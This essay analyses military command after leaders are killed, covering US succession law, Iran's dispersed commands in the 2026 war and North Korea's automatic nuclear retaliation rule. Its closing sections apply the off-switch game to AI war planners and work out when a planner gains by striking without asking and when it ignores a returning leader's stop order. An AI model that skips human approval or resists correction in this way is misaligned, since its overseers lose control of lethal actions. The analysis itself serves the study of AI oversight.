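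The planner might also have a stake in which claimant takes over. In 1868 Benjamin Wade, the president pro tempore of the Senate, voted to remove President Andrew Johnson from office. There was no vice president, so Wade would have replaced Johnson, but the Senate fell one vote short. A planner built to win a campaign would have a similar conflict of interest if one claimant wanted to win it and the other wanted to end it. Telling the planner to choose the claimant whose views were closest to the dead president's would make this worse. A lawful successor is free to abandon those views, and a planner that could reject successors for doing so would be treating the dead president's aims as fixed.

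Designers could remove most of this discretion by giving the planner a fixed order of succession. But a contractor's programmers would then have to answer questions that American law leaves open. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Succession* lists as unresolved whether the Speaker and the president pro tempore count as "officers" whom the Constitution allows in the line. If the programmers assumed that they do, the planner would obey the Speaker as commander of the air force after the president and vice president died; otherwise it would obey the secretary of state.

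Congress could instead write the answers into law, or name a panel of judges in different cities to certify the successor, so that the AI planner would only have to check the judges' signatures. It has not yet closed the gaps that the Continuity of Government Commission identified in 2003 and 2009. Ornstein and Marshall attribute this partly to congressional leaders' reluctance to give up their own places in the line.

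## Iran's forces after the killing of Khamenei in 2026

When American and Israeli airstrikes killed Ali Khamenei on February 28, 2026, the first day of a war, Iran had a legal procedure for replacing its supreme leader and a doctrine for fighting without one. A three-man council took over his duties the next day, while missile and drone units went on attacking neighboring countries under instructions they had received beforehand. A week later the president announced that the council had told the units to stop, but the attacks continued.

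### Mosaic defense

The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a paramilitary force that controls Iran's ballistic missiles and many of its attack drones, answered only to Khamenei. In 2005 it announced a doctrine called "mosaic defense". The Soufan Center's *Iran's 'Mosaic Defense' Strategy* (2026) traces the idea to American campaigns in Iraq, Afghanistan and the Balkans, where early strikes on centralized governments often changed the course of the war within weeks. Under General Mohammad Jafari, the Corps split itself into 31 commands so that no single strike could paralyze it.

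Each command has its own intelligence service, supplies, missiles and drones, according to the Indian think tank CAPSS (2026). Each also has authority to act on general instructions issued in advance, without live orders from Tehran. This arrangement predelegates the use of conventional weapons to far more commanders than Eisenhower wanted to trust with nuclear weapons.

Jafari designed the system mainly to defeat a land invasion, as Carvalho and Rego (2026) explain in *Mosaic Defense and Dispersed Command*. The regular army would meet the invaders first, and the Guards would then fight behind enemy lines with the Basij, a volunteer militia. A commander whose province has been invaded knows who the enemy is and loses little by acting without orders from Tehran. But if he fires missiles at another country, he may bring it into the war.

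Iran did not fight this way in June 2025. Israel killed many senior officers in the first 48 hours of that twelve-day war, and Iranian salvos became steadily less coordinated. Carvalho and Rego think the attack came too suddenly for Iran to prepare. In 2026, the American military build-up gave Iran time to do so.

### From the first strikes to the halt order

The strikes of February 28 also killed the commander of the Guards, the defense minister, the chief of staff and the head of the Defense Council, according to Rasanah's *Iran in a Week* (2026). Iran retaliated within hours, attacking Bahrain, Qatar and Kuwait, and reportedly fired 137 missiles and 209 drones toward the United Arab Emirates that day (Middle East Forum's *Tehran Apologizes for Gulf Arab Strikes as Missile Capability Crumbles*). Iran claimed to be aiming at American forces in the region, but it also hit civilian sites.

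On March 1 Iranian drones attacked the port of Duqm in Oman. The Jerusalem Post reported that one hit housing for foreign workers, injuring one of them, and that debris from another fell near fuel tanks. Oman was an odd target because it had just been mediating between Iran and the United States. Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi told Al Jazeera that the attack "was not our choice". Arab Times' *Iran's military units are acting independently* (2026) quotes him as saying that the units were "independent and somehow isolated" and were acting on "general instructions" given to them in advance. He added that the government had already told the forces to be careful about their targets.

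The interim council decided on Friday, March 6, to halt attacks on neighboring countries. President Masoud Pezeshkian, one of its three members, announced the decision on television the next day and apologized to the neighbors. He said the armed forces had "acted on their own initiative" after losing their commanders. He also said they had been using a kind of "fire at will" authority, according to Iran International's *Pezeshkian grilled after apologizing for ‘fire at will’ strikes on neighbors* (2026). From then on, they were not to attack a neighboring country unless an attack on Iran came from its territory.

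In the 17 hours from late Friday night in Tehran, two drones struck the Emirates, one of them at Dubai's airport, and Saudi Arabia said it had intercepted eight drones and a ballistic missile (Institute for the Study of War, *Iran Update Morning Special Report, March 7, 2026*, 2026). Some of these attacks may have come before the speech, but probably all came after the council's decision. Hours after the apology, falling debris killed a driver in the Emirates. On March 11, Iranian drones hit Oman again, this time at its oil facilities.

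Many Iranian politicians were angry about the order. Gholam Hossein Mohseni-Ejei, the head of the judiciary and another member of the council, said that some neighbors had made their territory available to the enemy and that "severe attacks on these targets will continue", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Pezeshkian’s Apology to Neighbors Triggers Backlash in Iran*. A lawmaker from Qom called the apology humiliating and wanted a new supreme leader chosen quickly. Meisam Nili, a conservative media activist, wrote that "any ceasefire is treason" and asked why Iran should retreat from the dead leader's strategy just before it had a new leader.

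Pezeshkian soon backed away from the apology. The Jerusalem Post noted that his office left it out of a later statement, and on Sunday he complained that the enemy had misinterpreted him. Araghchi said President Trump's announcement that Iran had "surrendered" to its neighbors had "almost immediately killed" Pezeshkian's attempt to calm things down (Harisi, *Iran’s President says forces ordered to stop Gulf attacks*).

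### Why the attacks continued

Araghchi's remarks suggest that Tehran could not reach its units. In mid-March, the Institute for the Study of War's *The War in Iran* (2026) judged that the Guards "almost certainly" lacked the command links for a centrally directed operation that held back some weapons and fired others. But an order to stop is much simpler to pass on than such a plan, and Pezeshkian gave this one on national television. Robert Tollast, an analyst quoted in RUSI's *Military briefing* (2026), thought that local commanders knew what to do without orders but still needed some command links. He suggested that missile crews might be using field telephones or messengers. A messenger arriving a day late might explain the attacks on Saturday, but a delay is less likely to explain the attack on Oman four days after the speech.

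Iran and the United States agreed to a ceasefire in April. When fighting broke out again in the summer, the Institute for the Study of War called it a "resumption of war", so someone had evidently been able to stop most of Iran's units in between. Iran may have repaired its communications by then, but any loss of control over the commands was not permanent.

There is better evidence that senior commanders did not want to stop. On the day of the speech, Khatam al-Anbiya, the headquarters that runs wartime operations, issued a statement. It denied any aggression against neighboring states and listed all American and Israeli bases in the region as primary targets. So at least part of the central command was working, and it publicly took a harder line than the president. According to an April report in opposition media, which the institute cites, Pezeshkian accused Ahmad Vahidi, the new head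 of the Guards, and Ali Abdollahi, the commander of Khatam al-Anbiya, of "unilaterally" escalating the strikes on Gulf states. Iran International's *Rift deepens between Iran's president and Guards chief over war, economy* (2026) had described a similar quarrel in late March. Both reports come from outlets hostile to the government, so they deserve some caution.

A commander who kept firing may not have been disobeying the leadership. Mohseni-Ejei, who sat on the council that held the supreme leader's powers, had said in public that the attacks would go on, so the commander could claim to be following him.

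The attacks may also have been deliberate policy, and the talk of isolated units an excuse offered to angry neighbors. The Middle East Forum argues that disorganized units could not have fired 346 missiles and drones at one country in a day. It adds that the government was unlikely to have regained control of the Guards by the end of the following week, because they lost more commanders during it. By then Iran could launch only a few dozen missiles and drones a day, and a halt would have let it present weakness as restraint.

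But 31 isolated commands could have fired a first salvo of that size without direction from Tehran if their advance instructions included a list of targets and a signal to begin, such as an attack on the capital. The salvo's size does suggest that somebody had planned the attacks on the Gulf. Ezzatollah Zarghami, a former head of state broadcasting, denied that the forces had been firing at will and cited Khamenei's words about a regional war. Araghchi's excuse could still be partly true, since leaders can approve a general plan to hit Gulf states without choosing a workers' hostel in Oman as a target.

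The wording of the order may explain more than any of this. On March 1 Pezeshkian had said that attacks on enemy bases would continue (Iran International's *Iran’s president says temporary leadership council has begun work* (2026)), and the March 7 order applied only to countries from which nobody was attacking Iran. His office later narrowed this further, saying Iran would not target states that did not cooperate with American attacks. Commanders therefore had to decide where the American attacks were coming from, which was in dispute. Gulf governments had repeatedly said they would not allow attacks from their soil. One Associated Press report that day, carried in OPB's *Iran's president apologizes for strikes on neighbors as strikes pound their cities* (2026), said the strikes were not coming from the Gulf states under attack. Another, *Iran sends conflicting signals on war* by Gambrell,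 Mednick and Magdy (2026), said they were coming from "U.S. bases and vessels in the region". An officer who believed the second report could keep bombing those bases and think he was obeying the president.

The condition does not cover Dubai's airport or a Saudi oilfield. Iran's mission to the United Nations suggested that American electronic defenses might have diverted weapons onto nonmilitary sites, but offered no evidence.

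The order probably failed because it left a large exception, and the commanders who had to interpret that exception wanted to go on fighting and had the support of a council member. Broken communications probably made this worse, especially in the first days and in the case of Duqm. Launch counts can't reliably distinguish a halt that partly worked from one that failed, because launches were falling anyway as American and Israeli aircraft destroyed launchers.

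An AI planner in charge of one of the 31 commands would have received several versions of its orders within a day. Pezeshkian told it to stop attacking unless attacks came from a neighbor's territory, Mohseni-Ejei told it to continue, and its military headquarters told it that bases were still targets. If the planner's goal was to inflict as much damage as possible, it would have a reason to accept any evidence that attacks had come from a neighbor's territory. A more cautious planner could look for what the orders had in common. None of them plainly called for attacks on civilian airports or oilfields, so it could stop those attacks at once and ask whether to keep attacking the bases.

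A recall order also works better if the receiving unit doesn't have to judge whether a condition has been met. The council could have told its forces to stop all attacks on six named countries until further notice, and kept the decision about whether a neighbor had joined the war. Iran would have given up some military advantage if a neighbor did join, and Mohseni-Ejei would presumably have opposed the order.

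### A successor who communicates in writing

Khamenei's son Mojtaba became supreme leader on March 8. In his first public comments, on March 12, he said Iran must keep the Strait of Hormuz closed to shipping (RFE/RL, 2026). By early July nobody had seen or heard him in public, and he had communicated only in writing, according to The Week's *Security threats or severe injuries?* (2026). Western reports described serious burns and leg wounds from the attack that killed his father. Iranian officials called the injuries superficial and blamed his absence on threats to his life. He missed his father's main funeral ceremonies and did not send even a written message (Hafezi and McDowall, 2026, *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability*). Iran has since released a clip of less than 15 seconds, with no date or location, that appears to show him talking with a group of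 men (The Jerusalem Post, *Iran releases undated video of Supreme Leader Mojtaba Khamenei*).

People have nevertheless treated the supreme leader's approval as decisive. In June Iran agreed to a memorandum of understanding with the United States, which he said he had approved only because of promises from Pezeshkian and the negotiators (The Jerusalem Post's *Mojtaba Khamenei*). The two countries soon exchanged attacks again, then agreed late in the month to halt them and resume talks (Iran Herald's *US, Iran Agree To Halt Attacks, Resume Negotiations, Officials Say*). By August they were back at war. By late October the fighting had paused, and mediators were offering Iran sanctions relief if it let United Nations inspectors into its nuclear sites. Iranian officials reportedly planned to show the proposal to the supreme leader (International Business Times' *Mediators Gave Iran a Proposal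 to Avoid Returning to War*, 2026), who had just restated his conditions for ending the war (Gestión's *Líder supremo de Irán insiste en condiciones para poner fin a guerra*, 2026).

Mojtaba Khamenei would be a harder case for an AI planner than a successor who only needs to prove his identity. A digital signature could show that a message came from his office, but not that he wrote it or was well enough to understand it. If a few advisers were writing in his name, the planner would be following their orders as if they were his. It could request a live conversation, but he might refuse because a call could reveal his location to the enemy that killed his father. The planner might do best to accept written orders to stop, where a mistake usually does less harm, and to require more proof before starting anything new.

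On August 10, orders issued in the younger Khamenei's name instructed Abdollahi to finish merging the General Staff, which sets military policy, with Khatam al-Anbiya. The elder Khamenei had separated the two in 2016. The Institute for the Study of War thinks the aim was to speed up wartime decisions and coordinate the Guards better with the regular army. Orders that day also formally appointed Vahidi head of the Guards and Abdollahi chief of the General Staff, jobs they had in effect been doing for months. The institute could not confirm that the younger Khamenei had made the appointments himself. If he did, he promoted the two men whom Pezeshkian had reportedly accused of escalating on their own, which suggests he did not much mind what they had done.

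The merger should make Iranian forces easier to direct and to stop, because one headquarters can now give orders to all of them. It also gives an enemy a more valuable target. The 31 commands still exist, so Iran seems to want a stronger central command as well as units that can act independently if it loses that command again.

### Who can end the war?

Fred Iklé, an American strategist and later a senior Pentagon official under Ronald Reagan, argued in *Every War Must End* (1971) that governments plan carefully how to begin a war but give little thought to how to end it. He wrote that the losing government is usually divided over whether to stop, and that those who favor peace risk being called traitors. Before the war can end, someone has to win that struggle and make the armed forces accept the result.

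Japan in 1945 is the best-known example. Its leaders were evenly split over surrender until Emperor Hirohito decided for it. Army officers tried to seize the recording of his announcement before it was broadcast, and he sent members of his family to commands overseas to make sure the troops there laid down their arms. If an American bomb had killed him that July, it is not clear who else could have settled the decision and gotten the military to obey it.

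Pezeshkian had no such authority in March. The Guards had obeyed Khamenei alone, and a council member contradicted the president within hours. Israel later killed Ali Larijani, a senior security official who had tried to present the leaders as united. Araghchi responded that "the presence or absence of a single individual does not affect this structure", The Jerusalem Post reported. That fairly described Iran's ability to keep fighting. On the first full day of the war, he had also claimed that mosaic defense would let Iran "decide when—and how—war will end", but in the following week Iran struggled to decide on even a partial halt.

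The killing of Khamenei removed the one man whose order to stop the Guards would almost certainly have obeyed, at a time when President Pezeshkian wanted to give such an order. But it did not make peace impossible. Iran accepted a ceasefire in April, under a leader who had been in office for about a month. Khamenei might well have refused one, since the hard-liners who opposed the halt believed they were following his strategy. Iklé recognized that a war sometimes ends only after new leaders replace those who are committed to it. The other side was also offering little, as Trump told reporters "We're not looking to settle" on the day of Pezeshkian's speech.

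An attacker's AI planner that ranks targets by how much their loss would weaken the enemy's forces will put the enemy's leader near the top. That ranking leaves out the leader's possible role in ending the war. If the attacker's government wants a negotiated settlement, the planner should tell it which people could deliver one and warn that killing them may leave nobody to accept its terms. The government may still choose to strike.

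Dispersed command makes it harder for a side that has lost its leaders to stop fighting. Suppose that each of 31 commands has a 95 percent chance of obeying a halt, independently of the others. The chance that all of them obey is about 20 percent (0.95^31). Even at 99 percent each, it is only about 73 percent. One command that keeps firing may be enough to break a ceasefire, because the enemy can't easily tell whether that command is acting alone or the other side has broken its promise.

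If the same halt order reached 31 copies of one AI planner, they would probably either all obey it or all disobey it for the same reason. That makes a clean ceasefire more likely than it was with Iran's commanders, but one badly worded exception could keep the whole force fighting. Copies that lost contact would still miss the order, so the advance instructions could let the authority to attack neighboring countries expire after, say, three days unless Tehran renewed it. An isolated unit in Iran would then have stopped those attacks on March 3 without hearing from anyone, though an enemy could also have stopped them by jamming the unit's communications for three days.

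## North Korea's rule on automatic nuclear retaliation

Under a law North Korea adopted in September 2022, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately" if an enemy attack endangers the command system for its nuclear weapons. North Korean state media published the rule straight away, whereas the Soviet Union kept its Perimeter system secret. Outsiders still know very little about what would happen if the rule were triggered.

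### Two texts under one headline

In May 2026 many news outlets conflated two texts from different years when they reported that North Korea had changed its constitution to require its military to launch a nuclear strike if a foreign enemy kills Kim Jong Un. The News International's *North Korea ‘will fire nuclear weapon’ if Kim is killed* (2026) is typical, and *North Korea updates constitution to require automatic nuclear strike* (Sinkewicz, 2026) relayed a similar story from The Telegraph.

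Article 3 of the 2022 law orders an automatic strike, a provision that was new at the time, as Davenport noted in *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* (2022). APLN's *The Nuclear Force Policy Law*, a commentary by the South Korean defense analyst Lee Sangkyu, describes the article's three clauses. The first gives Kim sole command, the second creates a state nuclear forces command organization to help him decide, and the third orders the strike, which is to follow a plan made in advance. The English version on the military website We Are The Mighty lists "the starting point of provocation and the command" among the targets.

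The new constitutional clause, Article 89, puts Kim in command of the nuclear forces and says he "may also delegate authority to use nuclear forces to the state nuclear command organization", according to the translation in the Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture* (2026). It does not mention an automatic strike. South Korea's government released the constitution in May, and North Korea posted its own copy in November. Sputnik's *朝鲜首次公布新宪法，承认存在朝韩两个国家* (2026) describes the same power to delegate in North Korea's copy.

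The News International attributed the automatic strike to a "revised Article 3" of the nuclear law, but the sentence it printed is nearly identical to the 2022 wording. Bulin's *North Koreaʼs constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike* distinguishes the constitution from the nuclear law in its text and conflates them only in its headline.

The killing of Khamenei, which several of these reports also gave as the reason for the change, cannot explain a sentence written in 2022 and may not explain Article 89 either. *Paving the Way for Hostile Coexistence?* (2026), published by 38 North, a website that specializes in North Korea, points out that the constitution seems to combine revisions from October 2024, January 2025 and March 2026. Only the last came after Khamenei's death, and nobody outside North Korea knows which revision added the nuclear clause.

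Specialists disagree about whether Article 89 changed anything. The Institute for the Study of War calls it North Korea's first mention of delegating nuclear command. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) judges it "highly probable" that practice has not changed, because the 2022 law already allowed delegation. But Lee warned in 2022 that reading delegation into that law might be excessive. His reading fits the wording better, since the 2022 sentence orders a strike without naming anyone who may decide on it.

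Article 89 names a command organization, but Kim has to give it the authority while he still can. If a missile kills him first, the organization has no authority under the clause, and only the 2022 order applies. The translated clause also has no expiry or provision for recall, both of which Eisenhower included, and it does not limit the organization to retaliation.

### A trigger wider than Kim's death

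Under North Korea's law, the trigger for automatic nuclear retaliation is a command system "placed in danger owing to an attack by hostile forces". An attack can meet this condition without killing anyone, though headlines describe the trigger as Kim's death.

Suppose South Korea responds to a border clash by jamming the radio network that North Korean artillery uses. Two nuclear-armed missile brigades use the same network, and they lose contact with Pyongyang for an hour. Kim is unhurt and talking to his other commanders by telephone. The South Korean officers who ordered the jamming do not know that the network carried nuclear orders. A brigade commander could still conclude that hostile forces had attacked the command system and put it in danger.

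Or suppose a South Korean missile with a conventional warhead destroys a bunker that holds both a general directing artillery fire and switching equipment for the nuclear forces. This meets the condition more clearly than the jamming does, although Kim is a hundred miles away and no nuclear weapon has exploded. Such a strike is quite possible, because South Korean war plans, as the Institute for the Study of War describes them, call for precision attacks on North Korea's missile launchers and "decision-making organs".

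Kim can still give orders in both cases, so the law contradicts itself. It gives him "all decisive powers" over nuclear weapons, yet it requires a strike without waiting for his decision. An officer who followed the third clause exactly could start a nuclear war that Kim was trying to avoid. Perimeter would not have launched in either case, because it required a nuclear explosion first.

If Kim died of a heart attack, the condition would not be met, because no one would have attacked. But a commander who suddenly stopped hearing from Pyongyang might not know why.

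The law separately lists even broader cases in which North Korea may choose to use nuclear weapons. APLN's *Comparing North Korea's Nuclear Forces Policy Laws*, by the South Korean scholar Jun Bong-geun, counts five, including ending a long conventional war and responding to a "catastrophic crisis" that threatens the state. Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies (NIDS) stresses that North Korea claims the right to act when it judges an attack on its leaders to be imminent, even a non-nuclear one. The automatic strike has a narrower trigger, since an attack must already have put the command system in danger. But the law orders that strike, while in the five cases someone can still decide not to fire.

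### Why promise to retaliate automatically

If an attack killed Kim, the surviving leaders would have good reasons not to retaliate. Retaliation would not bring him back, and the United States and South Korea have promised an "overwhelming and decisive response" to any nuclear attack. 38 North's *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022) raises the possibility that a successor would hold fire in order to survive. An enemy might kill Kim expecting this. A promise of automatic retaliation that nobody can withdraw removes that expectation, provided the enemy believes the promise.

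Invented numbers can illustrate when an automatic rule would matter. Suppose survivors who were free to choose would retaliate 30 percent of the time, and the rule would raise this to 90 percent. In peacetime, South Korea might see some benefit in killing Kim, but the harm from a nuclear strike on Seoul would be perhaps fifty times as large. Any chance of retaliation above 2 percent should then deter South Korea, so the rule adds no deterrence.

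In a crisis, South Korea may fear that the North is about to fire anyway. Striking first risks retaliation, and waiting risks the attack. Assuming the damage would be the same either way, South Korea should strike first only if it thinks an attack is more likely than retaliation would be. It would have to be more than 30 percent sure that an attack is coming if the North's survivors could choose whether to retaliate, and more than 90 percent sure under the automatic rule.

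The rule could prevent a war in a crisis, but a crisis is also when jamming, stray missiles and broken communication links are most likely. If a crisis brings a 2 percent chance of a false trigger, and a person in charge would catch nine out of ten of them, the risk of an accidental nuclear war is 0.2 percent. Without that person, it rises to nearly 2 percent. That person might lose his nerve after a real attack, but he might also notice that an attack isn't real before launching missiles that can't be recalled.

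The promise also has to look workable. The 2022 analysis in 38 North casts doubt on whether an automatic system would function under the stress of war. If enemies share that doubt, the rule does little to protect Kim, and he comes under pressure to use his weapons before he loses them.

38 North's *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine* (2026) recommends that South Korea respond by building an AI-driven "kill web" of satellites and drone swarms, which would cut the delay between spotting a mobile missile launcher and hitting it to almost nothing. North Korean officers would then have even less time to work out whether a silent network meant jamming, a fault or the start of a war. Jun warned in 2022 that the two Koreas' plans to strike first could collide through accident or misperception.

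### A machine, a standing order or a threat

"Automatically" could describe a machine that launches missiles when its sensors detect certain conditions. Lee thinks the system is probably similar to Perimeter, but he expects North Korea to try to build such a system in the long term, which suggests it did not have one in 2022. He describes North Korea's early warning as weak. A machine would also have to recognize "danger" to a command system, which is much harder to measure than a nuclear explosion.

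The word could instead describe a standing order to human officers, which is the more likely reading according to the 2022 analysis in 38 North. Kim would prepare or record an order in advance and give it to commanders when he feared that an attack might remove him. They would fire whatever weapons were available, from chosen sites at chosen targets. The command organization shows that people would be involved, but according to the analysis, Kim probably does not mean them to reconsider the plan. He might also store warheads and missiles in different places under different commanders, so people would have to put them together before a launch.

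Such an order suits a ruler who trusts nobody. Kim has replaced his senior generals far more often than his father or grandfather did, and naming a successor could create a rival. But the order is only useful for all-out retaliation, with little planning for what follows. It also fails if Kim does not send it in time. The Institute for the Study of War suggests that Article 89 may be a response to that weakness. North Korea now has an estimated 60 to 100 nuclear weapons and is spreading them among mobile launchers, which may be cut off in remote areas when an order comes.

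Alternatively, the word may mainly be a threat. A largely symbolic legislature passed the law, and Davenport doubts that it would stop Kim from acting differently if circumstances changed. But North Korea was slow to publish Article 89, which would be odd if its main purpose was to deter enemies. The constitution had been missing from the country's official website since March 2024, as Cole reported in *North Korea drops new constitution* (2026), and the new text did not appear there until about eight months after parliament approved it.

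Outside analysts rely mostly on published texts, missile tests and exercises. When Cheon wrote *DPRK’s NC3 System*, North Korea had made no official statement about how it commands its nuclear forces. It has since published some rules, but outsiders cannot check whether the equipment or the orders match them. None of these analysts mentions a North Korean test of anything like Perimeter's command rockets. North Korea holds exercises that simulate nuclear strikes, and according to the 2026 article on its doctrine in 38 North, they show growing skill at authenticating orders. One would expect this if people were to receive and carry out the order.

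The rule therefore seems most likely to be a standing order that North Korea publicized as a threat. An officer would then have to decide whether the command system was in danger. He might hesitate, but he would be under an order to fire, whereas Eisenhower's commanders only had permission.

### Publishing an AI planner's fallback

A government with an AI planner could announce its fallback objective for the same reason as North Korea. Suppose it declares that if a missile hits the capital and the cabinet is then silent for six hours, the planner will destroy the enemy's air bases. An enemy considering an attack on the cabinet would then know that killing its members wouldn't save the bases. The threat may even be more believable than one that depends on a colonel, who might hold back to protect himself or his family.

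Anyone who reads the announcement also learns how to set off the attack. A third country that wanted the two at war could fire one missile at the capital and cut the cabinet's cables, without hurting any ministers. The enemy could also prevent the attack by killing the cabinet and then sending convincing imitations of its messages every five hours.

A trigger for automatic retaliation is safest to publish when the only practical way to set it off is to commit the act it is meant to deter. For example, killing most of a cabinet and destroying three command centers would be hard to do by accident or to fake. But North Korea's wording may cover jamming a network, which is inexpensive, deniable and common in war.

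Vague wording like North Korea's is harder for an enemy to exploit, but it also leaves the enemy unsure what to avoid. If engineers translate it into a precise threshold for the AI planner, an enemy who obtains the software could learn that threshold. If they keep the vague wording, the planner has to decide during a war whether an hour of jamming counts as danger.

A government could instead publish some of the things that will not trigger the fallback. It might announce that neither loss of contact alone nor a single explosion ever will. Enemies would then know how to avoid an accident without learning the exact combination that leads to an attack. They would also learn that they can jam the network without triggering the planner, but that is a risk worth accepting if the alternative is a war that nobody intended.

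It is harder to decide whether survivors should be able to stop the planner. An enemy who has just killed the cabinet may threaten to destroy the capital unless the deputy prime minister recalls the attack. But without the power to recall it, she couldn't stop the attack even if she discovered that the missile came from a third country. Keeping that power probably weakens deterrence only slightly in peacetime, when even a small chance of retaliation is enough to deter an attacker and no attacker can be sure that she would give in. It weakens deterrence more in a crisis, because an enemy who already expects to be attacked may be willing to gamble on her giving in.

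## The off-switch game with a human who may not answer

The argument that a machine unsure of its aims will accept being switched off rests on a small mathematical model. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses this model to measure what such a machine gains by asking a person. In the model, the person always answers. Adding a chance that the person is dead shows how much reason the machine still has to ask, and in what sense a planner without leaders goes back to pursuing a fixed goal.

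### Acting, stopping or asking

The machine moves first. It can take an action worth U to the human, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action, which yields U, or switches the machine off, which yields 0. The machine's objective is to do whatever is best for the human, but only she knows U.

Let p(U) be the chance that she allows an action worth U. Waiting is then worth the average of p(U) × U, written E[p(U)U]. Without asking, the machine can act or stop, whichever is better on average, which is worth max(E[U], 0). The incentive to defer is the difference:

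E[p(U)U] − max(E[U], 0)

A rational human allows the action when U is zero or more and stops it otherwise. She keeps every good outcome and replaces every bad one with 0, so the average outcome can't be lower than the average of U, or lower than 0. The incentive is therefore never negative, and it is positive whenever the machine thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

Suppose that, when considering the strike on the enemy's power station after the ceasefire offer, the planner assigns a 60 percent chance that the cabinet wants to keep fighting, which makes the strike worth +100, and a 40 percent chance that it would accept the ceasefire, which makes the strike worth −120. Striking without asking is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 120 = 12. If the cabinet is certain to answer, the planner can ask first and strike only if the cabinet wants it to, which is worth 0.6 × 100 = 60. Asking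 therefore adds 48, which is the expected harm it avoids (0.4 × 120).

The incentive shrinks if the human makes mistakes. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. For a machine whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the incentive equals

σ² E[p′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here p′(U) measures how much more likely the human is to allow the action as it gets better, and C is the event that she overrules the machine's best guess. The second term is what the machine would lose if something overruled it at random, such as lightning striking the switch. A dead cabinet's silence doesn't depend on how good the action is, so the first term is zero and asking can't help.

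### When the answer may not come

Let r be the chance that an answer arrives in time. If silence means no strike, waiting is worth 60r, which beats 12 only when r is above 0.2. Below that, the planner does better by striking without asking. Designers who want silence to mean "no" therefore have to make it impossible to strike without approval, since just telling the planner how they will count silence won't remove its incentive to skip asking.

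If the planner instead acts on its best guess when it gets no answer, waiting is worth 60r + 12(1 − r), or 12 + 48r, minus the loss from delay. Waiting is better when 48r exceeds that loss. If delay loses nothing, the planner asks however unlikely an answer is. If the loss is 6, it asks only when the chance of an answer is above 12.5 percent.

The best guess can also be to hold fire. If the two probabilities were reversed, the strike would be worth −32 on average, so a planner that heard nothing would not attack the power station.

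A planner can ask more than once, but each silent hour makes it likelier that nobody is there. A formula for this comes from Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, who study office agents that can search old records, ask a busy manager, or get on with other parts of the job. If the records hold the answer with probability p, and each search would then find it with probability α, the chance that the next search succeeds after k failures is

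pα(1 − α)^k / (1 − p + p(1 − α)^k)

The same formula applies to repeated calls to a cabinet that may be dead. Suppose the cabinet has a 90 percent chance of being alive at the start and, if alive, a 50 percent chance of getting an answer through each hour.

| Silent hours so far | Chance that the cabinet is alive | Chance of an answer in the next hour | Value of waiting another hour (48r) |
|---|---|---|---|
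| 0 | 90% | 45% | 21.6 |
| 1 | 82% | 41% | 19.6 |
| 2 | 69% | 35% | 16.6 |
| 3 | 53% | 26% | 12.7 |
| 4 | 36% | 18% | 8.6 |
| 5 | 22% | 11% | 5.3 |

If each hour of delay reduces the payoff by 6, the planner waits through five hours of silence and then strikes. If each hour reduces it by 15, the planner strikes after three. When the planner strikes after five hours, there is still a 22 percent chance that the cabinet is alive, and about a 9 percent chance that the cabinet is alive and would accept the ceasefire.

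Wang and colleagues assume that the human is available in each period with a fixed probability above zero, so she is never gone for good. Some of their results still apply to a planner whose leaders may be dead. An agent with other work to do can be better off asking sooner, because the answer may arrive while it works. A planner could ask about the power station early and keep defending its own airfields while it waits.

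They also show that when several agents share one human, the best question for her to answer next depends on all the questions waiting, so scoring each question separately does not give the best order. A minister who has just taken over a government would face this problem, with questions arriving from planners, generals and foreign governments at once. A planner may therefore be unlikely to get an answer even when a lawful successor is alive and well.

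### How a fixed objective comes back

If no answer will ever come and the planner has nothing else to consult, it can't learn more about its objective. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe it as well known that a machine in this position behaves exactly as if it had been given the average of all the objectives it considers possible.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) gives a proof, adapted from a 2007 result by Ramachandran and Amir, that the plan with the highest average score under the possible objectives is also the best plan under the average objective. A plan's score is the sum of the rewards it collects, and the machine can't adjust its plan to the true objective because it will never find out which one that is. So any plan's average score under the possible objectives equals its score under the average objective, and both ways of scoring rank the plans in the same order.

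Suppose the planner in the example has a third option, cutting the station's power lines, which would disable it for a week. This is worth +50 if the cabinet wants to fight and −20 if it would accept the ceasefire. On average, destroying the station is worth 12, cutting the lines 22 and doing nothing 0, so the planner cuts the lines. A second planner, whose written orders contain only the numbers 12, 22 and 0, would do the same. As long as the cabinet stays silent, nobody could tell the two planners apart by watching them.

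In this sense the planner has a fixed goal again, which is to maximize the average. But that goal differs from the one designers would have written if they had simply picked the likeliest aim. A planner certain that the cabinet wanted to fight would destroy the station, because that scores 100 instead of 50. The uncertain planner's doubt still affects what it does, because the possible −120 is part of the average, but it no longer gives the planner a reason to wait for news.

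The average also depends on how bad each mistake would be, which is hard to learn from a leader's past choices. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, point out that preferences reveal how someone ranks options but not the exact value they place on each. The cabinet's record might show that it prefers a ceasefire to a ruined power station, without showing whether the −120 should be −60. At −60, destroying the station is worth 36 on average, so the planner destroys it.

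### Three parts of fixed-goal optimization

People fear a fixed-goal optimizer for three reasons: its objective no longer updates, it pursues that objective without limit, and it resists later correction. When leaders can't answer, only the first is unavoidable, and only while the planner has no other way to learn.

A planner does not have to pursue its objective without limit just because no one answers. The average-objective result identifies the plan with the highest score, but designers can restrict which plans the planner may choose from, whether or not anyone answers.

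It also doesn't follow that the planner will resist correction. Suppose it still has its two guesses about the cabinet and treats a lawful order as evidence of which one is right. Its objective has stopped changing only because no evidence is coming in. If a deputy prime minister gets through on the third day, the planner can update again, and her answer about the next strike may be worth another 48. If the planner expects this might happen, it has a reason to keep its receivers working.

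A programmer could ruin this with a small shortcut. The planner behaves the same during silence whether it uses its full set of guesses about the objective or only their average, so it would be simpler to make the fallback a list of averages and drop the guesses. Every test without contact would give the same result. But if the deputy then called and ordered the planner to stop, it would learn nothing about its objective from her order, and obeying her would only lower its score. Designers should therefore also test what happens when contact returns.

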